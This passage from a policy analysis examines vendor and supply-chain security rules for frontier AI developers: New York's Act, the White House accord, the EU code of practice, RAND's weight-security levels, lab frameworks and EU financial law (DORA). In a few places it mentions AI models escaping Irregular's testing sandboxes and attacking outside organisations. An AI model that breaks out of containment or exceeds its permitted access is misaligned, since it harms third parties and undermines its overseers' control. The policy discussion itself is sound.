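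New York may go further later, because the regulator it chose has experience with vendor security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make and enforce rules under the Act. The department already requires banks and insurers to have written security policies for their vendors, covering background research, login protection, encryption and notice of breaches. It could try to write similar rules for AI developers, although the developers might argue that the Act doesn't authorize them.

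### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. The signatories promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

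The accord wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) doesn't mention suppliers. The controls concern what models can do and how they behave, and they include a promise that models won't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That kind of behavior is what went wrong at Irregular, and a developer could hardly keep the promise without checking its testers' sandboxes. But the promise has no obvious bearing on thefts from an analytics or labelling firm.

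The companies later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so some might not cover vendors. The audits may not reveal these differences soon, because there is no deadline for finishing them, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each auditor will also be a new vendor, quite possibly with access to sensitive systems.

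Amazon and Microsoft, which supply cloud computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic, aren't among the signatories. Google is, but the accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models and sets no separate duties for companies that host another developer's models. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could write one set of vendor rules for all six companies.

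### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect each model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, but the requirement also applies to those that don't sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

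A signatory must first state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least criminals or other outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. It then has to put suitable protections in place for the model's whole life, until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Among other things, it must:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
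- encrypt the weights and restrict who can reach them
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights
- test whether its defences work

The register is probably the most useful of these protections for controlling vendors, because a developer must find out exactly where each cloud provider keeps a copy to complete it. A signatory can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same goal.

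The code also defines reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt. But the code binds only the developer, and its security commitment is about models, so Mercor's labelling instructions and Mixpanel's user records fall mostly outside it.

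### RAND's five security levels

None of these texts specifies how capable an attacker the developer must withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes a scale for this. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, co-wrote the report. The scale defines each level by the attackers a developer at that level should be able to stop, with rough figures for the size of the attack.

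| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
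| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND treats purchased equipment, outside code and vendors with inside information as possible ways for attackers to get in. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the model. A developer that followed this advice strictly would rent from fewer cloud providers.

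RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A developer would then have to trust its cloud provider less while a model is running, but would still have to trust the chip's maker. For the highest level, RAND proposes completely isolated networks, which would rule out much of the remote access that testers and contractors have today.

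The levels are a research proposal, so nobody issues an official certificate. They apply to model weights wherever they are stored, so a developer whose own offices meet level 4 is still exposed to attacks that level 3 is meant to stop if a provider keeps a copy behind level 2 defences.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both companies "at or just below" level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. In August, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its defences weren't enough against sophisticated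 insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques.

A rating at or just below level 3 would mean that the companies can resist most criminals but not a determined state. But the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. The published accounts don't make clear who did the assessments or whether they covered the cloud providers' data centres.

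Anthropic replied that protecting the most powerful models from states is a national security problem and needs more investment. It told the newspaper that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development. According to Protothema, OpenAI didn't respond immediately but later said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply.

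Rosen said a higher level would require isolating systems from outside networks, restricting staff access and strengthening supply-chain controls, which would slow work somewhat. Anthropic has begun some of this work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software dependencies with its own code, partly written by Claude.

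Replacing outside packages with private code should reduce the risk of another compromise like LiteLLM's, but private code can also have flaws. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its replacements will also get less outside scrutiny. Outsiders noticed the tampered LiteLLM and TanStack packages within hours because so many people used them, but nobody outside Anthropic will be watching its private code.

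### Developers' own safety frameworks

Developers also publish frameworks that base security measures on how dangerous a model is. The 2025 versions of four such frameworks contain little about vendors, though developers revise the frameworks often.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the clearest rule. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard (on Anthropic's scale, not RAND's), Anthropic had to document how the model would meet it even on a partner's systems with different safeguards. The rule covered cloud providers that ran the model, but it required only documentation, and the standard wasn't meant to stop state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic. The standard also concerned theft of the weights, so it wouldn't clearly have applied to the contractor whose account reportedly let outsiders use Mythos.

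OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists supply-chain security, limited access and independent audits among the safeguards for highly capable models, but describes them only in general terms. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, so outsiders can at least tell which attackers Google wants to defend against. It doesn't set separate rules for vendors, which matters less for a company that owns most of its data centres. Meta's framework allows only a small number of experts to access its riskiest models. It promises protection against theft only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable, wording that would be hard to enforce in a vendor contract.

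The frameworks concern models, so none of them does much for training data at a labelling firm.

### How EU financial law treats technology vendors

The EU regulates banks' reliance on outside technology much more closely than AI developers' reliance on it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what banks and insurers must put in their contracts with technology vendors. Every contract must specify where the vendor keeps data, whether it may subcontract, how it will help in an incident and when the customer can end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the vendor must also take part in simulated attacks, let the customer and its regulators inspect it, and keep the service running while the customer moves to a replacement.

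These terms would be among the hardest for an AI developer to get from a cloud provider. DORA requires every bank it covers to have them in its contracts, so a provider that refuses them risks losing much of its European financial business.

Each bank must also give regulators a register of its technology contracts. The regulators can then see how many banks rely on the same vendor and designate the most important vendors as critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. European supervisors can demand documents from these vendors, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A vendor that won't supply information or allow an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a vendor with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500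 million over six months.

The supervisors' recommendations aren't binding, however. A vendor can decline to follow one and explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the vendor.

DORA already affects AI developers through their bank customers. A bank that uses ChatGPT Enterprise for an important function needs OpenAI to agree to the contract terms DORA requires, including conditions on OpenAI's subcontractors. But DORA's supervisors focus on whether banks can keep operating safely, and they have no particular mandate to protect model weights.

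### Should AI have similar rules?

The best argument for a law like DORA for AI is that it would legally bind the cloud providers that hold model weights, however much a developer depends on them. It could also protect third parties that have no contract with anyone involved, such as the organisations that models attacked from Irregular's sandboxes.

Competition is another reason, because security takes time and a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, though none of his five main principles is specifically about vendors. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies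 to them, perhaps starting from the industry's best practices. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" on security.

One objection to detailed rules is that they go out of date. The European Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and it began to apply more than four years later. A list of AI security measures written in 2022 would not have covered testing whether a model can escape from a vendor's sandbox. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator update the details, as New York has done, but companies are then less certain what they will have to pay for.

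Rules for every vendor would also burden small firms most. If only the largest labelling firms could afford to comply, developers would depend even more on a few of them. Regulation can produce paperwork without improving security. Thezvi doubts that mandatory audits would have much force, and the allegations against Delve show how an audit can fail even when the customer reads the report. DORA is too new to offer much evidence that direct supervision reduces breaches.

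Finally, an AI regulator would have to recruit people who understand both model security and data centres. Financial regulators had inspected banks for decades before they started inspecting the banks' technology vendors. The AI regulator's register of where each developer keeps its weights would also be an obvious target for the state hackers that supervision is meant to keep out.

These objections apply much more strongly to a law covering all vendors than to one covering only companies that hold the weights of the most capable models. OpenAI lists only six cloud infrastructure firms and Anthropic four, with some overlap. All are large enough to pay for inspections, and European supervisors already oversee three of them under DORA. A narrow law could require these firms to follow the developer's limits on copying weights, report any suspected theft to the developer within hours and let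 an independent inspector check their defences. It would not cover vendors such as labelling firms and analytics providers, but developers usually have enough bargaining power to insist on good terms with them.
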